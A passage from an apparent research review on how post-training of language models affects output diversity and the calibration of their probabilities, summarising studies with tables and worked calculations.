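The dispute is partly about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or added weights. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model.

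On grade-school mathematics, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The accuracy of the pretrained SmolLM3 3B kept improving until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

Under this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' results don't contradict the hypothesis, because a higher score may need more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only give upper limits on program length, since a shorter program might exist. They also note that the models' post-training included training data for this benchmark, which could explain part of the drop in length.

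The change in probabilities can still be large. A 545-byte program can shift most of a model's probability to different outputs, as can a one-line instruction. The hypothesis explains well where early chat models got their facts, but it holds up poorly as a claim that alignment barely changes the output distribution.

Post-training may also add abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would not have produced on its own. But reinforcement learning tied closely to a reference model may only make existing behavior more common. Knowing the type of training method is therefore not enough to tell whether a model learned new behavior or existing behavior became more common.

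### Which stage narrows the distribution?

In "Mysteries of mode collapse", an early forum post on this subject, the pseudonymous writer janus reported that text-davinci-002 kept answering "97" when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while an earlier base model spread its answers much more widely. Janus connected this to RLHF, but added a correction after it emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples without using RLHF.

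*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which did undergo RLHF. The collapse to "97" did not recur. Across four prompts asking for a random number, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two trained models. The reply argued that RLHF's KL penalty should keep a model's entropy near its starting level, although a small penalty does this only weakly.

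Commenters objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A model can spread probability over many wordings at every step and still end every story with a wedding. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002.

The Olmo 3 results support the objection, because they show a drop in variety of meaning that a handful of random-number prompts could not have revealed. Karouzos and colleagues found that, for creative stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning version, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

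Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and then trained with PPO at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model, all at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted one another, showed no clear difference.

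Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF. The reward model alone doesn't explain this. When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the SFT model for each post and kept the one with the highest reward, the kept summaries varied across posts about as much as ordinary SFT summaries did, or more.

When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, diversity fell further, even though a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's diversity. One possible reason is that their training did not reach the optimum. They found no meaningful difference in diversity on a second task, instruction-following, and suspect that their measures work poorly on longer responses. Because their baseline was the SFT model, the experiment can't measure how much diversity SFT had already removed.

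In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues followed a series of models through each step of a controlled pipeline. They measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from the diversity of complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This helps explain how the forum writers could disagree about the same models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study attributes the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

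Published checkpoints now allow direct comparisons between training stages. The first three rows of this table give Yang and colleagues' branching factors for story writing. The last two rows add the effect of DPO to Karouzos and colleagues' earlier figures for SFT. These figures measure differences in meaning as a share of the base model's level.

| Model | Change during SFT | Change during preference training |
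| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo 2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow, an open RLHF pipeline | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 (DPO or PPO) |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | −62% | −4% (DPO) |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruct version | −38% | −23% (DPO) |

SFT removed more variety than preference training in four of the five cases. The forum reply was therefore right that RLHF isn't the special cause of mode collapse, though Kirk and colleagues' results show that RLHF can add to the loss. Preference training has less variety left to remove when SFT has already removed most of it, as in the Olmo 3 reasoning version. SFT can also widen a distribution, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that whether it widens or narrows one depends on the model and dataset.

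In the RLHFlow pipeline, iterative DPO left the model with a higher branching factor than ordinary DPO or PPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeatedly collecting preferences on the model's latest outputs exposes it to responses that a fixed dataset would miss. But PPO also trains on fresh samples from the model and ended at the same branching factor as ordinary DPO, so fresh samples can't be the whole explanation.

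## Are the probabilities of aligned models still calibrated?

The probabilities of aligned models are usually not calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions, which supply most of the evidence. A base model's probability for an answer tends to match how often such answers are right, provided the prompt makes the answer format clear. After alignment training, the same model typically assigns its answers much more probability than their accuracy justifies. The size of this gap varies widely between model families, and there are exceptions.

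### The first measurements

Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single-token letter, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) used this format to test Anthropic's base models, which had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, which has deliberately misleading wrong answers, and LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt.

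Calibration also depended on the answer options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, because even the 52B model chose that option too rarely. So the claim that base models are calibrated holds only for certain ways of asking the question.

In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of these models after RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The three answers from earlier, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, show how this could work. If training multiplied every logit by 2.5, the probabilities would become 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01. If the top answer is right 67% of the time, the model would now be overconfident in it by 25 percentage points. A temperature of 2.5 divides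 the logits by 2.5, which would restore the original probabilities exactly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, and OpenAI writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Post-training barely changed the average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model.

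Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots and describe them as showing GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI attributes the change to post-training as a whole, so we can't tell from the plots how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

The plots also pool the probabilities of all four options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it would if they showed only the chosen answer. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and is right 70% of the time. The gap for the chosen answer is 0.27. Each of the other options is right 10% of the time on average, a gap of 0.09, so the average gap over all four is 0.135.

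### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared base Llama and Llama 2 models with their chat versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, on seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every aligned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. At larger sizes, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

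They separate two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure which option is right, and it may be unsure whether to begin its response with a letter at all, since it could start with "Let's think step by step" instead. The probability of a response is the product of the two:

p(response) = p(answer | format) × p(format)

Suppose a base model begins its answer with an option letter 30% of the time and, when it does, picks B with a probability of 0.6. The probability of B as the next token is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model looks severely underconfident, even though its choice among the letters is calibrated. With five example questions in the prompt, the model almost always begins with a letter, so the probability of B rises to about 0.6, which matches the accuracy. He et al. found this pattern in the base models, especially the large ones.

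Alignment training changes both the format of a model's answers and the probabilities it assigns to them. Ideally, it would change only the format, as examples in the prompt do. Aligned models tended to answer with a letter immediately, but they were overconfident with or without examples. In a test of 7B models, both SFT and preference training raised confidence, regardless of how accuracy changed.

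He et al. then tested whether training could change only the format of the model's answers. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 13B to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with "(A)" or "(B)" as the answer, and varied which tokens counted toward the loss. When only the opening parenthesis counted, the fine-tuned model with no examples in the prompt was about as accurate and as well calibrated on MMLU as the base model with examples. When the letter counted, with or without the parenthesis, the model became overconfident.

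This is good evidence that training on answers can cause overconfidence on unrelated questions. They attribute the overconfidence to SFT examples, which assign all the probability to the given answer and so push the model toward certainty. But pretraining text also has just one continuation at each position, and log loss there is still lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. Something more must be involved, such as memorization. Judging duplicates may also be easy, so that high confidence was justified during training but not on exam questions. The remedy is also hard to apply more widely because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to separate format from answer in an open-ended response.

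They also tried the fixed temperature of 2.5 on Llama 2 70B Chat. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, it lowered ECE in 42 and raised it in 15. In professional law, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.08, but in jurisprudence it rose from 0.07 to 0.24. All 15 subjects that got worse had started with an ECE below 0.16. A single temperature corrects the average overconfidence but overcorrects in subjects where the model was only slightly overconfident. He et al. did better by choosing a temperature for each task that brought the aligned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. With five examples per task, this was the only method they tested that improved calibration on all seven tasks.

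### How large is the gap in newer models?

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured the gap in more recent open models. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. "Aligned" means the instruction-tuned version that the developer released.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned | ECE, base | ECE, aligned |
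| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Calibration got worse in every pair, while accuracy in the Gemma and Qwen models changed by no more than three points. The aligned Gemma 3 12B was right 39.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.53. If it had given every answer 100% confidence, its ECE would have been 0.60.

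Calibration worsens because the models become much more confident. On GPQA, a set of very difficult graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after alignment, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

Among the aligned Gemma models, ECE on MMLU-Pro falls as size increases, apparently because the larger models are right more often, not because they are less confident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence is about 80% for the 1B model and between 93% and 96% for the other three.

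Llama 3.1 8B is a milder case, with an ECE of 0.19 and a five-point gain in accuracy. *DiCal* (2026) reports a change in the same direction for this model on the original MMLU, where the base version was well calibrated and several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. The difference between Llama and Gemma suggests that the severity depends on the training recipe, but the recipes differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which difference is responsible.

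### Averaging the base and aligned weights

Hu and colleagues also tested a way to get some of the calibration back. Because an aligned model starts as a copy of its base model, the two have the same set of weights with different values, and one can compute a model in between:

new weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × aligned weights

At λ = 0 this is the base model and at λ = 1 the aligned one. The main experiments used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but the straight-line average gave nearly identical results. The method needs no training and no labeled data. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, where IFEval is a test of following explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count:

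| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% |

An equal mix of the base and aligned models removes about half of the calibration error that alignment adds, and it is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either model. Adjusting the temperature can't improve accuracy because it doesn't change which answer ranks first. The accuracy gain over the aligned model is more than four points for the 12B and 27B Gemma models and less for the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues offer a geometric interpretation but no formal theory of why a mix should outperform both models.

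They conclude that calibration and capability need not be a strict trade-off. This holds for knowledge questions, but the last column shows large losses on other tasks. At the equal mix, Gemma 3 12B loses 30 points on IFEval, and its score on the hardest problems of a competition mathematics benchmark drops from 55.8% to 43.0%. Its ECE of 0.27 is still about eleven times the base model's.

No single value of λ works for every family. With Llama 3.1 8B, λ = 0.9 lowers ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.19 to 0.06, almost the base model's level, without reducing accuracy there, but IFEval accuracy falls from 73.0% to 39.2%. With Gemma 3 12B, the same λ lowers IFEval accuracy by less than one point but recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration.

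Averaging also weakens safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer, Gemma 3 12B scores 86.4 when fully aligned and 58.2 at λ = 0.9. Hu and colleagues argue that the mixtures add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That is a reasonable point about releasing weights, but it doesn't make a mixed model safe for a company to offer its customers. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before any such use.

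### Rephrasing the question

All the results so far concern the probability of an option's letter. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, looked at agreement among free-form answers instead. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (search questions), and drew 12 answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.6. In one condition, all 12 answers came from a single phrasing of the question, and in another, two came from each of six paraphrases. They measured how much the 12 answers differed in meaning and used this to predict whether the model was right. The table gives the AUROC of those predictions.

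| Dataset and model | One phrasing | Six phrasings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Agreement among sampled answers was a worse guide to correctness in the chat model than in the base model. Paraphrasing the question hardly helped the base model but closed about half of this gap for the chat model. This would happen if the chat model often gave the same answer to one wording but a different answer when the wording changed, because repeated samples from a single wording would then not show its uncertainty.

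Cox and colleagues call their measure calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, so their result is evidence of a second problem besides inflated confidence.

They conclude that the base model generalizes well across wordings and that post-training may cause it to overfit to particular ones. The direct evidence for this is limited. With two phrasings of each TriviaQA question, differences between the phrasings accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 34% in the base model's. If wording made no difference, sampling noise would produce about 17%. Both models were therefore sensitive to wording, the chat model only slightly more so. With six phrasings, the two were almost equally sensitive.

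### Where calibration held or improved

Some aligned models have a lower ECE than their base models. He et al. found this in tests without example questions, where the base model was underconfident because it put little probability on the answer letters. An aligned model that answers with a letter straight away can have a lower ECE on such a test. Adding examples sometimes removed this advantage. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, examples improved the base models' calibration, but the aligned models were no longer well calibrated.

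Calibration also depends on the kind of training. Zhu and colleagues found no significant rise in calibration error from RLHF after SFT, and the error didn't grow with more epochs of RLHF. But SFT had already made their model less calibrated, so the result doesn't show that RLHF would preserve the calibration of a well-calibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in one Mistral family, the model trained only with SFT was better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO.

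*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the clearest recovery of calibration. The study further trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, using SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO on identical data. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, the SFT data were the model's own correct responses. After SFT, the model had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, so overconfidence from reinforcement learning need not be permanent. But the training data covered all seven benchmark tasks in the evaluation and included exercises in judging whether an answer was right, so the low ECE may not carry over to other tasks.

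In the same study, further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the model more accurate. A drop in ECE that comes about this way can be misleading. If a model gives every answer 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15, but its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Because the two models are from different generations, this comparison can't show what alignment training did to either.

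### What developers publish

OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no published calibration results for nine later releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The developers' reports on all nine give results for dozens of other benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

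A missing result doesn't mean a model is badly calibrated, or that its developer never checked. For the six families with downloadable weights, outsiders can often measure calibration themselves, as Hu and colleagues did for Gemma 3. But GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have no public base versions, so nobody outside the companies can compare their calibration before and after alignment training.

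For frontier models, the only comparison in this report of calibration before and after post-training is the one for GPT-4, from 2023. Extrapolating from smaller open models is risky because the gap between the base and post-trained versions differs so much between Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Post-training has also changed since 2023 and now includes far more reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which may affect calibration differently. Most of the measurements cover short answers to questions with one correct option, whereas people now use these models largely for long responses and multi-step work.

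Developers could supply much of the missing evidence with little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration metrics require only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer, and that most of the benchmarks in these reports already provide both.

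## Why does calibration fail: is knowledge lost, or do the probabilities change meaning?

Most of the evidence suggests that the probabilities change meaning. Pretraining pushes the probability of an answer toward how often such answers are right. Training on rewards pushes a model to give its best answer every time, so a probability near 1 may mean only that the model ranked no other answer higher. But some aligned models also rank possible next words less accurately than their base models do, which sharper probabilities alone can't explain.

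### The probability of giving an answer

If A is the right answer to 70% of a large group of questions that a model can't tell apart, and B is the right answer to the other 30%, the model's log loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.7, because log loss is a proper score.

Now suppose A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.70. The same incentive discourages a model from abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

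A KL penalty reduces the push toward certainty only slightly unless the penalty is strong. On these questions, A earns an average reward of 0.7 and B earns 0.3. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55, raising them from 2.3 to 127. The model then answers A about 99% of the time, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other groups of questions, again starting from a calibrated reference model.

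| Share of questions where A is right | Probability of A under log loss | Under reward, β = 0.1 | Under reward, no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99996 | 1 |

With the penalty, the probabilities keep their order, and anyone who knew β could recover the 70% from 0.992. In practice, the values are too close together to be of much use. If A has a probability of 0.992, 50 sampled answers will all be A about two-thirds of the time. Without the penalty, the output probability no longer contains the information, though other parts of the network might.

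OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 confused many readers. In a 2023 post, the forecasting blogger Damien Laird wrote that the plots seemed to show post-training making GPT-4 a much worse forecaster, and he credited forum comments by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, with clearing this up. Christiano gave the example of a model that assigns answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance. A user would want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answer B one time in five. The probability that the model says A then differs from the probability it assigns to A being right. In a pretrained model with a suitable prompt, the two are roughly equal.

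Laird points out that a chatbot's stated confidence is a separate number from its output probabilities. A chatbot might write "90%" as its forecast while its output distribution gives the text "90%" a probability of 80%.

Another participant in the forum discussion objected that on a plain yes-or-no question, only accuracy should decide which answer is best, and that a reward that worked as a proper score would keep the two probabilities equal. Someone else said Christiano's account didn't explain why the post-trained GPT-4 was much better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%.

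Simple sharpening might produce that pattern when there are four options. Suppose a calibrated model gives the options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training squares these and rescales them to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The option at 0.30 is still right 30% of the time, but the one at 0.53 is right only 40% of the time.

### What log loss guarantees about meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the two probabilities should match in base models even when an answer can be worded in many ways. For each question, they group all possible responses by meaning. The most probable group, such as all responses that mean "Paris", has total probability c. The model is calibrated if, among questions with the same c, the most probable group is correct for a fraction c of them.

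They then consider multiplying the probability of every response in the top group by e^τ, for all questions with a given c, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such reweighting, with τ chosen separately for each value of c, lowers its log loss.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the top group is right on a share a of the questions, the reweighting changes the average loss by

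ln(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the extra probability on right answers. At τ = 0 the slope is c − a. Because the curve is convex, τ = 0 is its lowest point only if c = a. For a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best τ is −0.44, which lowers the log loss by 0.023 nats per question. For the reward-trained model above, with 99% confidence and 70% accuracy, a full correction would lower it by 0.78 nats. Training on log loss would therefore push strongly toward that correction, but rewarding right answers doesn't create that pressure.

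Kalai and colleagues used the same slope in their argument about strings, but only for a single threshold. This version covers every confidence level and groups responses by meaning.

The theorem doesn't establish whether training will produce the reweighting. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This one requires the network to look ahead. To shift probability toward "Paris" answers, it must estimate g, the chance that a response continuing with a given candidate token will end up meaning "Paris", and multiply that token's probability by 1 − g + g e^τ.

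Under this theory, a base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give, even if it can't identify the right one. The theory doesn't predict whether models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR will be calibrated.

### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and measured confidence by how much the responses agreed in meaning.

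Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

The closest comparison is the Mistral 7B family, where the base model and the SFT version were both better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT applies log loss to the responses themselves, whereas DPO applies it only to raters' choices between responses. But one model family is weak evidence, and the DPO model also had more training than the SFT model.

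The good result for SFT seems to conflict with the studies by Zhu, He and their colleagues, in which SFT made models overconfident. A remark by Nakkiran and colleagues about image classifiers suggests an explanation. Developers of classifiers often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise, because they care about the error rate, whereas developers of language models usually stop before that point. SFT over several epochs can also continue past that point. The theorem concerns loss on the questions used to measure calibration, so it doesn't guarantee good calibration in a model that has memorized its training responses.

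### When reasoning comes before the answer

Step-by-step reasoning also made base models poorly calibrated, so alignment training isn't the only cause of miscalibration. The base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only a weak plurality of the model's answers.

Suppose a model answers each question 50 times, and its confidence is measured as the share of samples that give the most common answer. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the errors scatter over many different wrong answers, the most common answer will nearly always be right, but the measured confidence will be only about 0.6. This mismatch arises without any missing knowledge, because the confidence measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while the accuracy measures how often a vote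 among 50 attempts does. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

According to the theory, calibration fails because it is difficult for the model to predict its final answer before reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated when the add-on's prediction was close to that distribution. The add-ons did badly for step-by-step reasoning, where calibration was also poor, and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on one dataset. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't establish that being unable to predict the answer causes miscalibration.

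### Reward models that favor confident answers

Real reward models also respond to how confident an answer sounds, whereas the reward discussed so far depended only on whether the answer was right. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to about 3,000 pairs of better and worse responses. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The researchers tested ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a chat model whose implicit rewards can score responses. The table shows how often each model gave the higher reward to the first response in a comparison.

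| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better response, high confidence over low | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response, high confidence over low | 87% | 59% |
| Worse response over better, no confidence shown | 8% | 25% |
| Worse response with high confidence over better with low | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM thus gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, even poor ones, and the difference was often large enough to change which response scored higher. RLHF can amplify this bias. If a response ending in "Confidence: 9" gets a reward 0.5 higher than the same response ending in "Confidence: 3", then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident version by e⁵, or about 148. This bias directly affects stated confidence, but it doesn't explain why the token probability of a bare answer letter rises.

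The effect on trained models is less clear than the effect on rewards. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened the calibration of stated confidence compared with SFT. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it was higher in 8 of 12, each time by less than 0.02.

That run is a weak test of the bias because its training prompts never specifically asked for a confidence score. A second run kept the biased reward model but added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's ECE was then higher than after SFT in 9 of 12 comparisons. On professional exam questions answered with reasoning, it rose from 0.46 to 0.55 while accuracy barely changed. Mistral's ECE was higher than after SFT in 6 of 12 comparisons.

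Even so, RLHF can't be the only source of stated overconfidence. On grade-school mathematics with reasoning, the SFT-only Llama model was right 55% of the time and had an ECE of 0.44. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was already about 98%.

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone. It strips out the stated confidence s, scaled from 0 to 1, scores the remaining response as r, and gives a final reward of

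r + 2 (r − running average of r) (s − 0.5)

High confidence then raises the reward for above-average responses and lowers it for below-average ones. When Llama answered commonsense questions directly, ECE was 0.17 with ordinary PPO, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted formula. Accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%.

The models' stated confidence moved closer to their accuracy on average, but it became no better at separating wrong answers from right ones, with the AUROC staying between 0.56 and 0.58. The reward formula gives little reason to expect better separation. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so for any response the highest expected reward comes from stating either 0 or 1. Under a proper scoring rule, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 0.7.

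### Answers in the model's own turn

The chat format also contributes to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the format from that of training. It tests base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of all four options. With both versions prompted in the same plain format, instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131. Adding the chat format raised it by another 0.027. Most of the increase therefore comes from the change in weights, and prompting a tuned model in the plain format removes only a small part of it.

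They then asked the tuned models how likely a given answer was to be correct. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence as the token probability of "true", as a stated percentage, and on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

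| Measure of confidence | Open models, confidence | Open models, ECE | GPT-5.2, confidence | GPT-5.2, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "true" | +16 points | +0.10 | +8 points | +0.08 |
| Stated percentage | +18 points | +0.18 | +11 points | +0.09 |
| Verbal scale | +27 points | +0.26 | +22 points | +0.11 |

The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. It is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in what the user wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would make sense if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment they placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including options it would never have picked. One prompt also said "your answer" and the other said "the answer", which may explain some of the gap.

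The confidences weren't coherent probabilities under either prompt. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn, and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn. When totals are this high, anything that lowers confidence in all the options will reduce ECE, so the better calibration under the second prompt is weak evidence that the model is judging each answer more accurately. Better evidence comes from some of the wrong answers, which models gave almost no confidence when the user supplied them but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. In those cases, the same weights could detect an error that the confidences under the first prompt didn't reveal.

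### Does the information survive?

Several results suggest that alignment training preserves much of a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The six tuned models in the chat format were about 5 points more accurate on MMLU than their base versions, so they hadn't lost the answers. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed one RLHF model's calibration by adjusting only the temperature, which can't add information. A 2025 study by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, reports that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are right.

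Ranking can still get worse. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, agreement among repeated answers was a worse guide to correctness in the chat model than in the base model, but rephrasing the question removed about half of the difference, so some of the apparent loss came from how they asked.

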